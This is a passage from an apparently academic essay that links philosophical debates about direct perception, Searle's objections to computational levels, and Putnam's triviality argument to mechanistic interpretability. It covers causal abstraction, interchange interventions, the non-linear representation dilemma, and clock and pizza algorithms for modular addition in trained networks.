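Egan argues in *Vision*, an encyclopedia article, that the dispute is about what happens after the light reaches the eye, rather than how much information the light contains. Direct theorists may agree that seeing takes a great deal of neural processing, but they deny that this processing has any true psychological description in terms of representations, beliefs or calculations. In their view, psychologists should therefore treat the mechanism as a black box and leave its workings to physiologists. On this reading, Gibson's view is a fairly clear denial of an intermediate level.

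Shimon Ullman, a colleague of Marr's, defended that level in *Against Direct Perception* (1980). His objections were mainly theoretical, and they required a definition of "direct" that could turn out to be false of human vision. Ullman took the word to mean that the link between the stimulus and what we perceive can't be broken down into simpler, meaningful psychological steps, not that no processing takes place, which nobody believes. By this standard, the table of sums adds directly, but the school method doesn't. A psychologist who found such steps in how we perceive a property would refute the claim that we perceive it directly.

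Ullman's main example was how we see an object's shape from its motion. In one of his demonstrations, a computer displayed dots as if they were on the surfaces of two transparent cylinders, one inside the other. Any single frame looked like a random scatter of dots. When the cylinders turned, viewers saw both at once.

This is puzzling because a moving flat pattern could come from any number of solid objects bending and stretching as they move. But Ullman proved that if the object is rigid, three distinct views of four points that don't all lie in one plane are enough to fix its shape. The theorem assumes views without perspective, in which distant things don't look smaller. Most objects around us are fairly rigid, so a visual system that assumed rigidity would usually be right.

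In his account, the system first matches the dots in one frame to those in the next, and then uses these matches as an intermediate result to compute a rigid shape. The account also predicts characteristic mistakes. Egan gives the example of a mass of jelly moving through space, which a system that assumed rigidity would probably get wrong.

Ullman's theorem by itself doesn't count against Gibson, because it shows that the changing light contains enough information to specify the shape, as Gibson had claimed. Ullman also needed people to work out the shape by something like his steps, and the details didn't fit very well. Lappin, Doner and Kottas (1980) found that people could see a solid object turning after only two frames, though their displays had exaggerated perspective, which provides extra information. Others later reported similar effects without the exaggerated perspective. So people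 don't always need the three views that the theorem requires. They may still match dots between frames, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Gibson's defenders complained that Ullman had misunderstood him. Gibson never claimed that perception just pairs each stimulus with a percept, or that picking up information has no parts. The parts were movements of the body, head and eyes, which continually adjust to one another rather than follow a fixed sequence. This corrects Ullman's account of Gibson, but it does little to explain how people see the cylinders. Someone can see them while sitting still, and in that case whatever happens between the dots and the cylinders happens inside the head.

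Marr thought Gibson had come closer than anyone to asking the right question, which was what vision computes and why. But he also thought Gibson had badly underestimated how hard it is to detect invariants, and had failed to see that detecting them is an information-processing problem.

In *How Direct Is Visual Perception?* (1981), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that Gibson's theory explained nothing because it could be made to fit anything. For example, all shoes, and only shoes, have the property of being a shoe, so we could say that people see that something is a shoe by picking up that property. Unless Gibson restricted which properties count as invariants, this explanation was as good as any other. They also argued that light carries information about a scene only in the sense that the two are correlated. To use the correlation, an animal has to get from the pattern in the light to a belief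 about the scene, and they thought this step is an inference.

Michael Turvey and three other followers of Gibson replied in the same year that an animal can directly pick up only properties that laws of nature connect to patterns in the light. This blocks the silly answer about shoes, but it also makes the theory much narrower. As Egan observes, the things an animal can eat, can cut with or should run from affect the light in many different ways. Edible things probably share no single pattern in the light. The animal seems more likely to identify the object by its shape, colour or texture and then classify it as food, which would be a procedure with an intermediate stage.

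Gibson's theory therefore seems much more promising for explaining how people steer through a doorway than how they recognise food. This is a problem for both sides, because it suggests that some parts of vision may need an intermediate level and others may not.

### A dog called Ludwig

In *The Explanation of Cognition*, the philosopher John Searle (1997) asks how his dog Ludwig skilfully caught tennis balls in his mouth after they bounced off a wall. On the view Searle was attacking, Ludwig unconsciously followed a rule: jump in line with the angle at which the ball leaves the wall, and put your mouth at a point on its curved path. To find that point, he would have had to allow for the ball's speed and bounciness and for air resistance.

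Searle thought this rule would be useful to someone building a robot dog, but he saw no reason to think it was in Ludwig. He thought the rule described the dog's jumps but didn't cause them. Ludwig was trying to catch the ball, and his brain was built in a way that made him good at it.

Searle's *causal reality constraint* requires an explanation of cognition to cite real features of the world that work as causes. Rules can meet this requirement. When Searle drove in Britain, he followed the rule "drive on the left", and the content of that rule helped to cause what he did. The rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre of the road" would have produced the same driving in a British car, but it doesn't explain his driving because he wasn't following it.

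This example is more helpful to cognitivists than Searle seems to have intended, because putting the driver in a French car, which has its steering wheel on the left, would easily show which rule they are following. A driver following the first rule will stay on the left of the road, and one following the second will cross to the right. Two procedures can agree on every case seen so far and still produce different behaviour under new conditions.

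Research on catching suggests that Searle was right about the complicated rule. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that if a ball is flying straight towards you and will land where you are standing, it appears to climb at a steady rate. (More exactly, the tangent of its angle above the horizon rises steadily, if we ignore air resistance.) If the climb speeds up, the ball will land behind you, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. So you can catch the ball by running so that the climb stays steady, without working out where it will land. Dennis Shaffer and colleagues (2004) fixed small cameras to the heads of two dogs and found that the dogs chased frisbees in a similar way, by keeping the disc moving in a straight line at a steady speed across their view.

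Gibson would have liked this explanation because it does without the parabola and the landing point. However, the dog's brain still has to register how the disc is moving across its view and use that to steer, so the explanation includes a definite quantity that a later process uses. Searle was right that cognitivists had chosen the wrong intermediate result, but that doesn't mean there was none.

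### What Searle's arguments show

Searle had two objections to the algorithmic level. The conceptual one is that no physical system runs a program intrinsically. A banknote has mass whether or not anybody is around, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that symbols and programs are like money. Nothing in the physics of a circuit makes one voltage a 1 and another a 0. A stricter definition of computation might rule out the claim that a wall runs a word processor, but Searle thought that even then nothing would be a computer without an observer.

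Searle used the same point against the cognitivists' solution to the homunculus problem, which was to keep dividing the work until only switches were left. He replied that even these switches handle 0s and 1s only because an observer interprets them that way, so the solution still needs a homunculus outside the system.

Even if all of this is right, it can't settle whether a given system has an intermediate level. The conceptual objection applies to every calculator, whether it carries digits or looks up its answers in a table, and those two kinds obviously differ. Searle also accepted that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same form as a running program, though he insisted that the pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the neurons. But a stage doesn't need extra powers, only some physical state that serves as the carry, so that the answer changes when the state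 does.

The empirical objection is that the extra level adds nothing to the explanation. Searle had already made it in *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), where he granted that we can describe vision in terms of neurons and in terms of what a person sees, but added that "we don't need to suppose there is another level". He later compared vision to hammering. We could say that a nail computes how far to go into the board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but that wouldn't help us understand hammering. Similarly, a word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but that doesn't show that typewriters run word-processing software.

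Searle's best example was a famous 1959 paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues had recorded from nerve fibres leading from a frog's eye to its brain. They found that one kind of fibre keeps firing when the edge of an object moves into its field and stops there, regardless of the object's size or the shape of its edge. Searle said he had never heard anyone dismiss this as mere hardware and ask which program the frog was running. He said the computational level is "just irrelevant" once you know how the frog's visual system really works.

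I doubt that the frog supports him. Lettvin and colleagues called these fibres "sustained contrast detectors", which describes what their firing signals to the brain. Their account includes an intermediate result, the presence of an edge, which the eye sends to the brain to use. It doesn't look like a computer program, but it is much closer to an algorithmic description than anything we could say about a nail.

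In *To Think or Not to Think*, Rapaport (1988) had replied to the earlier book that Searle overlooks a third level. Searle described the mind as a feature of the brain, much as solidity is a feature of a lattice of molecules. Rapaport illustrated the missing level with the theatre. Hamlet is a role, Laurence Olivier is an actor, and Olivier-playing-Hamlet is the performance. Just as other actors can play Hamlet, something other than a brain might be able to implement a mind.

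This is a good argument against tying minds to biology, but Rapaport's third level is the performance an actor gives in the role, not the algorithmic level. We can't infer from the performance whether the actor works in steps, since the table, the school method and the voting machine could all "play" addition.

The same review also addresses Searle's suggestion that the structure of the brain might simply constrain what people do, with no rules or theories intervening. Rapaport answered that nobody thinks a theory intervenes. The theory formally describes those constraints, and if it is computational, we can write it as a program. On this view, an algorithm is a description of how the neurons are organised, not a rival cause of behaviour, and the description can be wrong. Rapaport also allowed that the brain may sometimes do something without calculating it, but saw no reason to think that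 it always works this way.

Searle never accepted this kind of reply, as a later exchange about eye movements shows. When you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes the other way by the same amount, which keeps the image steady. Searle said that the rule "move the eyes equally and oppositely" describes the reflex but plays no part in producing it. The philosopher Martin Davies disagreed, holding that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its inputs and outputs have the right kind of content and the same causal explanation covers every case that fits the rule. The reflex meets this standard because one mechanism handles every turn of the head. Searle answered that this was only physiology, since the reflex involved no mental operation.

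Davies's test is valuable for our purposes even if Searle was right about the mind. A different entry in the table of sums explains each answer, whereas the same carry mechanism in the school method helps to explain every sum that needs a carry. We can state this difference without deciding whether either machine has a mind.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Gibson's theory applies least well to neural networks. He was explaining how an animal finds its way around by moving, but a network that labels photographs receives still images and can't move to get a better look. If such a network turned out to have stages, that would be little evidence that a walking animal needs them.

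Searle's conceptual objection is also much weaker for a trained network. He said that programmers, designers and users interpret an ordinary computer's input, its output and the processes in between. In a trained network, people interpret only some of this. Engineers design the matrix arithmetic and decide which numbers stand for which words in the input and output. But nobody writes the procedure that training may produce, or decides what its intermediate results should mean.

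Researchers might find an activation in a network trained to add and call it a carry. Searle could fairly say that the name comes from them. But if they change the activation and the answer changes as the school method predicts, that result doesn't depend on the name. They have discovered something about how the network works, much as Lettvin and colleagues did with the frog.

Searle listed eight requirements for following a rule, including that the agent could become conscious of the rule and could choose to break it. He found only two of the eight clearly present in explanations like Marr's. The content of the rule must help to cause the behaviour, and it must be that particular rule and not another with the same results. Only these two matter for deciding whether a network adds by carrying.

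The empirical objection does apply to neural networks. Searle himself made the connection in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). One merit he saw in connectionism was that at least some of its models show how a system might turn meaningful input into meaningful output without rules, inferences or anything else meaningful in between. He added that the models might all be wrong.

He was right that this is possible, and the voting machine comes fairly close to being an example. But he couldn't tell that a network was an example just from knowing that no one had programmed rules into it. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had described a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. In the units between its input and its output, they found different patterns of activity for vowels and consonants. This shows that a network may contain something meaningful that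 no one put there by hand, though it doesn't show that this network used the distinction between vowels and consonants as a step.

Searle also proposed explaining behaviour that looks rule-governed as Darwin explained the traits of organisms, without supposing that anything follows a rule. Fish have their shape because of their genes, not in order to swim well, and fish with that shape survive. Likewise, the eyes move as they do because of how the visual system is built, and animals with steady vision survive more often. Trained networks could be explained in a similar way. The network answers 85 because of its weights, and it has those weights because training adjusted them until its answers were correct.

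This explains why the network gets its sums right. But training, like natural selection, keeps whatever works, so the explanation would be the same whether the network had learned a lookup table, a carrying procedure or a set of voting rules.

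## When does a network run an algorithm, and when does it only fit one?

To find out which algorithm a trained network runs, researchers have to match the numbers inside it to the steps of a candidate algorithm. But such a match may be far too easy to find, a problem philosophers noticed long before anyone tried to interpret a language model.

### A wall that runs a word processor

Searle's example was the wall behind him. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements presumably has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. On the textbook definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in the brain.

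Two years earlier, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. His argument applies to anything that keeps changing. For example, a rock warming in the sun has a slightly different temperature each second. We can label four successive temperatures "adds the units", "carries 1", "adds the tens" and "gives 85", which are the steps of the school method for adding 47 and 38. Under these labels, the rock goes through the right states in the right order, so it has apparently added the two numbers.

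This relies on what philosophers call the *simple mapping account* of computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) explains that the account requires only that we can map a system's states onto a program's so that the system's states follow one another in the same way as the program's.

The rock doesn't run the algorithm, because it would have warmed up just the same if the sum had been 41 + 38, which has no carry. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejected Putnam's argument and gave a stricter account, on which a system runs a program only if its causal structure mirrors the program's. This includes *counterfactuals*, or what the system would have done in a different state.

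Counterfactuals aren't enough by themselves. Someone could attach a dial to the rock, with one position for every sum, and label the rock's states separately for each position. The labels would then supply an answer to every sum anyone might have asked about. So Chalmers also required the program's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the physical parts must affect one another as the program's parts do. In the school method, for example, changing the carry must change the tens digit of the answer but not the last digit.

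*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers, including Chalmers, who responded to the problem, generally by putting further constraints on the mapping. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied that over a limited time, any open physical system still goes through the same series of states as a program running on a particular input. His objection matters if you think that going through those states would make a system conscious, but it matters much less for explaining how a network adds, because that explanation has to cover more than one sum.

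A milder version of the problem is harder to avoid. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) argued that even the stricter accounts let one physical system implement several different automata at once.

### Swapping one site between two runs

Researchers can change any activation in a network and run it again, whereas nobody can rearrange the molecules in a wall to test whether it is running WordStar. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses such changes to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be using, choose a *site* in the network (a group of units) for each of the algorithm's intermediate results, and check whether changing the site has the same effect as changing the result. If it always does, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

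The changes they make are *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, the *source*, and record the activations at the site. Then they run it on another input, the *base*, but replace the activations at the site with the recorded ones. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. The base is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source is (4, 5, 7). We copy one site from the source run into the base run. If the site holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network will add 4 + 5 from the source to 3 from the base and give 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, the network will add 1 from the base to 5 + 7 from the source and give 13. The full list of possibilities is longer:

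| What the site contributes | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| The third number | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |
| The first and second | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The second and third | 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 |
| The first and third | 4 + 2 + 7 = 13 |
| All three | 4 + 5 + 7 = 16 |

We therefore can't tell from an output of 13 whether the site holds the sum of the last two numbers or of the first and third. The source (4, 5, 6), which Geiger and colleagues used to illustrate the method, is worse, because both "first two" and "last two" predict 12. The source (2, 4, 7) is better, because each of the eight possibilities predicts a different output. But even a well-chosen pair tests only one case, and a network might use the site differently for other inputs.

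So researchers test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, which is the share of pairs on which the altered network and the altered algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{L\leftarrow s_i}(b_i)=A_{V\leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\right]$$

*n* is the number of pairs, and *bᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the base and source of each pair. The first term in the brackets is the network's output on the base after we copy site *L* from the source run. The second is the algorithm's output after we copy the intermediate result *V*. The brackets equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if every source is the same as its base, the IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. The measure is still in use, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

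The score depends on which pairs we test, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify them. Suppose the network starts by adding the last two numbers, and we test the hypothesis that it starts by adding the first two. With numbers from 0 to 9, the wrong hypothesis still predicts the right output for 6.7% of all pairs, those where the first and third numbers change by the same amount. Testing only such pairs would give the wrong algorithm a perfect score.

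Even with a perfect score on every pair, the site might hold copies of the first two numbers, which the network hasn't added yet. Copying the site's contents would replace both numbers at once, so every output would be as predicted even though the network never computed their sum as a separate step. To rule this out, we would also have to show that the two numbers are no longer separately available at the site, for instance because no swap there can replace just the first.

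### Turning the map

Trained networks often spread an intermediate result over many units that also do other things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reviews work on such networks and uses as an example a task that psychologists have long given to children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Some researchers thought this task required symbols, but ordinary neural networks can learn it.

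The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares these two intermediate results. Researchers looked for the intermediate results in a trained network and couldn't find any groups of units that held them, but they did find them after rotating the activation space. The activations of two units can be pictured as a point on a map. If a result depends on how far north-east the point is, neither its east-west position nor its north-south position is enough to determine the result. But if you turn the map by 45 degrees, the result lies along a single axis.

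In *distributed alignment search*, researchers train the rotation until swaps along the new axes produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. This should make us a little nervous, because they are training part of their measuring instrument to give the result they are looking for. A rotation is fairly simple, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows complex mappings.

### When the mapping does the work

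With a flexible enough mapping, we can find a carry in a table of stored sums. In the earlier network with 10,000 units, each active for one pair of numbers, we could say that the carry is 1 whenever the active unit is one of the 4,500 for pairs whose last digits add up to ten or more. When the network is adding 47 and 38, we could define changing the carry to 0 as switching off the unit for 47 + 38 and switching on the unit for 40 + 35. The output then changes from 85 to 75, as the school method predicts.

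But the table doesn't carry. We did the arithmetic ourselves when we chose 40 + 35 as the replacement. We couldn't have removed the carry by moving the activations along a single direction, because a given move pushes the output towards the same answer whatever the sum, whereas removing a carry has to lower the answer by ten, turning 85 into 75 and 62 into 52.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the trick is very general. If there are no limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

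- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The interventions in this theorem use only values that the network could reach by swaps between inputs, as in the three-number example.

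Roughly, the second condition means that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. The mapping can therefore use a layer's activations to identify the input, look up what the algorithm would output, and put in activations that lead to that output. These conditions aren't very demanding, though some real networks may fail the second or third. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for an untrained transformer, if we ignore rounding.

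The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so the researchers also tried to find such mappings by training. They tried one kind that picked out groups of units, one that allowed rotations, and a more flexible one that was itself a reversible neural network.

A network with three layers of 16 units, trained on the matching-pairs task, got over 99% of the answers right. With rotations, the two-stage algorithm fitted the earlier layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network held its intermediate results. With the flexible mapping, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested where those results were held. The flexible mapping also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

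They also tested an algorithm whose intermediate result was a copy of the first object. A network that had only passed the objects along without comparing them should fit this algorithm. The algorithm's IIA stayed at about 50% with all three mappings, but further experiments suggested that the object was still there and that even the flexible mapping wasn't powerful enough to make the swaps. A failed search may therefore be as misleading as a successful one if it is taken as evidence that the network discarded the object and kept only the comparison.

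The results for language models were more striking. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on completing sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the flexible mapping fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

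An untrained model can't do this task, so the mapping must have supplied most of the solution. But when the mapping was trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with different names, the IIA was low.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If they allow only rotations and other linear mappings, they may miss results that a network encodes in a more complicated way. But almost every algorithm fits if they allow any mapping, so a fit is no evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

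### Many explanations of one tiny network

Limiting the mapping may still leave several algorithms that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to list every explanation of a network small enough to do so nearly exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then see if either check succeeds.

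They used both main strategies in mechanistic interpretability. The first is to find a circuit that does the task by itself, then interpret its parts. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations in which every unit acted as some logical step, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, using interchange interventions. A search using just two algorithms found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These mappings used groups of units without any rotation, so ruling out complicated mappings wouldn't have helped.

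The huge total is somewhat misleading. The circuit interpretations only had to be consistent with the activations, not to pass the intervention test. The 159 mappings did pass it, but many of them put the same algorithm in different places. XOR is also an unusually weak test because, apart from some random noise, the network has only four possible inputs, and so only 16 pairs of base and source. Still, two different algorithms passed the strictest test available on the same network, much as Shagrir's argument would lead us to expect.

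The problem got worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

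But a network trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This is encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, because a network that does more with the same units probably has fewer to spare. However, nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models, and researchers have proposed rival algorithms for networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock.

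Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict and control a network, we might similarly be content with any explanation that works. That is a reasonable defence of such explanations as useful, but it is less satisfying if we want to know which intermediate results a network actually has. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because in these experiments simplicity didn't single one out.

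### Which mappings explain anything?

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem by accepting that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits. We can use the mapping, at least in principle, to control the network in the algorithm's terms, and they think a minimal definition of implementation need not require more. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

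They describe a circuit for the matching-pairs task that works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches but never uses this record, and no part of it works out whether the second pair matches. With a suitable mapping, the circuit still implements the two-stage algorithm. The mapping computes the missing result from the record and the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too.

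This example seems to me decisive against using the minimal definition to look for stages. The circuit's final step uses neither of the two intermediate results. The algorithm's second result even comes from the answer it is supposed to help produce.

Their own test of a good explanation is whether it predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we think she does it by comparing two judgements of sameness. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to solve the task with arrows. Researchers have made similar predictions about a language model that judged whether a price fell between two numbers. They used linear mappings to locate the model's intermediate results, and this helped them predict how it would do on variants of the task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. When an algorithm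 depends on a contrived mapping, we have little reason to think it will help us predict what the network does with new inputs.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the *Explanatory View Hypothesis*, that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call the ideal explanation of this kind the *ur-explanation* and argue that it is unique. An explanation can have the same outputs as the network and still be wrong. It is *explanatorily faithful* only if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer.

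This is the right thing to want, but it doesn't avoid the difficulty about mappings. A network's activations are lists of numbers, so to check whether they match a step like "carry 1", we need a mapping between the two, and we have to decide which mappings to allow. If we required the explanation to consist of the activations themselves, we wouldn't need a mapping, but the best explanation would then just be the forward pass.

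The hypothesis also doesn't imply that networks work in stages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may have memorised answers or may use bags of faulty heuristics. For those networks, the ur-explanation would presumably describe the stored answers or the heuristics. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the further conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

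### Choosing the limits in advance

At least three reasons for limiting the mapping don't depend on which algorithm we are testing. This matters because limits would be worthless if researchers chose them to get the algorithm they wanted.

One good reason to try linear mappings first is that each unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before, so it can easily read a quantity that lies along a direction. If we need an extra network to decode a quantity, the next layer may not be able to use it. This doesn't justify ruling out all other mappings, since several layers together can decode what one cannot. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol in the direction of an activation pattern and the symbol's position in the pattern's size, which a linear mapping can't separate. Geiger, Harding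 and Icard knew of no intermediate result in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear mapping.

Another reason is that the mapping is part of the explanation, so its length should count. The school method takes a few lines to state, but a mapping that finds it in the table has to specify replacements for thousands of different entries. Describing the table would be simpler. This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that good explanations compress what they explain. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra length a gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

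We can also test the mapping on networks where we already know the answer. If a kind of mapping finds the algorithm in an untrained network, finding it in a trained one is little evidence that the trained network runs it. Linear mappings do fairly well on this test. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the IIA of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear mappings may learn some of the task themselves. Testing on new names is a similar check, and it is stricter than testing on new sentences with the old names.

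A researcher can set all these limits before choosing an algorithm to look for, so they aren't circular. They won't always leave a single explanation, as in the case of the XOR network. But we can use them to distinguish the school method from the table, which is often the distinction we need for the existence claim. Suppose we find a carry along one direction in a network, changing it alters sums we didn't use to find it, and the same search finds nothing in an untrained copy. Then the carry is a real cause of the network's answers, and Putnam's rock has no comparable cause.

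## Where the textbook algorithm is known, do trained networks use it?

Arithmetic and board games are good places to look for intermediate steps because we already know sensible procedures for them. A network that adds might carry digits, and a network that plays chess might try out moves and replies. Researchers have found intermediate results in several networks trained on such tasks, but they are rarely those the textbook algorithm would produce.

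### Adding round a circle

In *modular addition*, numbers wrap around when they pass a limit, as hours do on a 12-hour clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock, it is 1 o'clock. The textbook method is to add as usual, then subtract 12 if the result is more than 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with the numbers from 0 to 112, which wrap round at 113. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs during training and learned to get nearly all the others right. But it doesn't find the ordinary sum and subtract 113. It turns the numbers into angles:

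1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole number of 113ths of a full turn, and the network represents this point by its coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* to get those of their sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is 1 if *c* is right and less than 1 if it is wrong:

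$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. It does all this on five circles at once, each with a different *w*, and adds up the scores.

The network does not need to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours, since the best wrong answer would score 0.998 out of 1. If the network's five circles count equally, no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6 out of 5.

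The angle of the sum is a stage, because the next step uses it. Nanda and colleagues found it along ten directions in the activations of the multi-layer perceptron, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Deleting everything except those ten directions halved the network's error, while deleting only those ten made the network do worse than guessing. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and the accuracy didn't change.

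The researchers found this method by noticing regular waves in the network's weights. A researcher who had tested only for "add, then subtract 113" might have concluded that the network had no intermediate results.

Training also took the network through two different procedures. After about 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised the training pairs and got most of the others wrong. Over the next 8,000 passes, the trigonometric method gradually formed in the weights, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Then the memorised answers faded and the network quickly learned to handle new pairs, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. It answered the training pairs correctly both before and after this, so no one could have told from those answers that it had gone from something like a table to something like an algorithm.

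### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the *clock* and argued that very similar networks use another one. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention layers can do. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it couldn't vary with the input, and these networks seemed to average the coordinates instead.

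On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint between 12 and 4, and both pairs add up to 4. The numbers 6 and 10 also make 4 once we subtract 12, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, towards 8. So to find the sum, the network only has to work out which line through the centre the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this method the *pizza*, because it amounts to finding which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in. In symbols, the midpoint is

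$$\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right]$$

The part in square brackets gives the line, which depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the numbers, and this dependence is the method's weakness. On a clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ.

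Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. When they reduced a network with fixed attention to one circle at a time, its outputs were less decisive for numbers that were nearly opposite on that circle. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in these outputs, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle but 91% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The full networks with fixed and with ordinary attention both got every sum right.

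Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in neat circles, compared with 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues used a strict standard for neatness, but they left the other arrangements largely unexplained.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the division between clocks and pizzas in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded example networks from the original study and looked at what reached the first layer of units after attention. The supposed clock and the supposed pizza both had the same flat disc of midpoints there. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the pattern was almost the same with fixed and ordinary attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

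This changes our picture of how the network reaches the angle of the sum, but the network still reaches it. In the pizza algorithm, the next step is to double the midpoint's angle, which gives the angle of the sum. Simple units can do this approximately because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. So a network may have a given stage even if researchers have misdescribed the steps before it.

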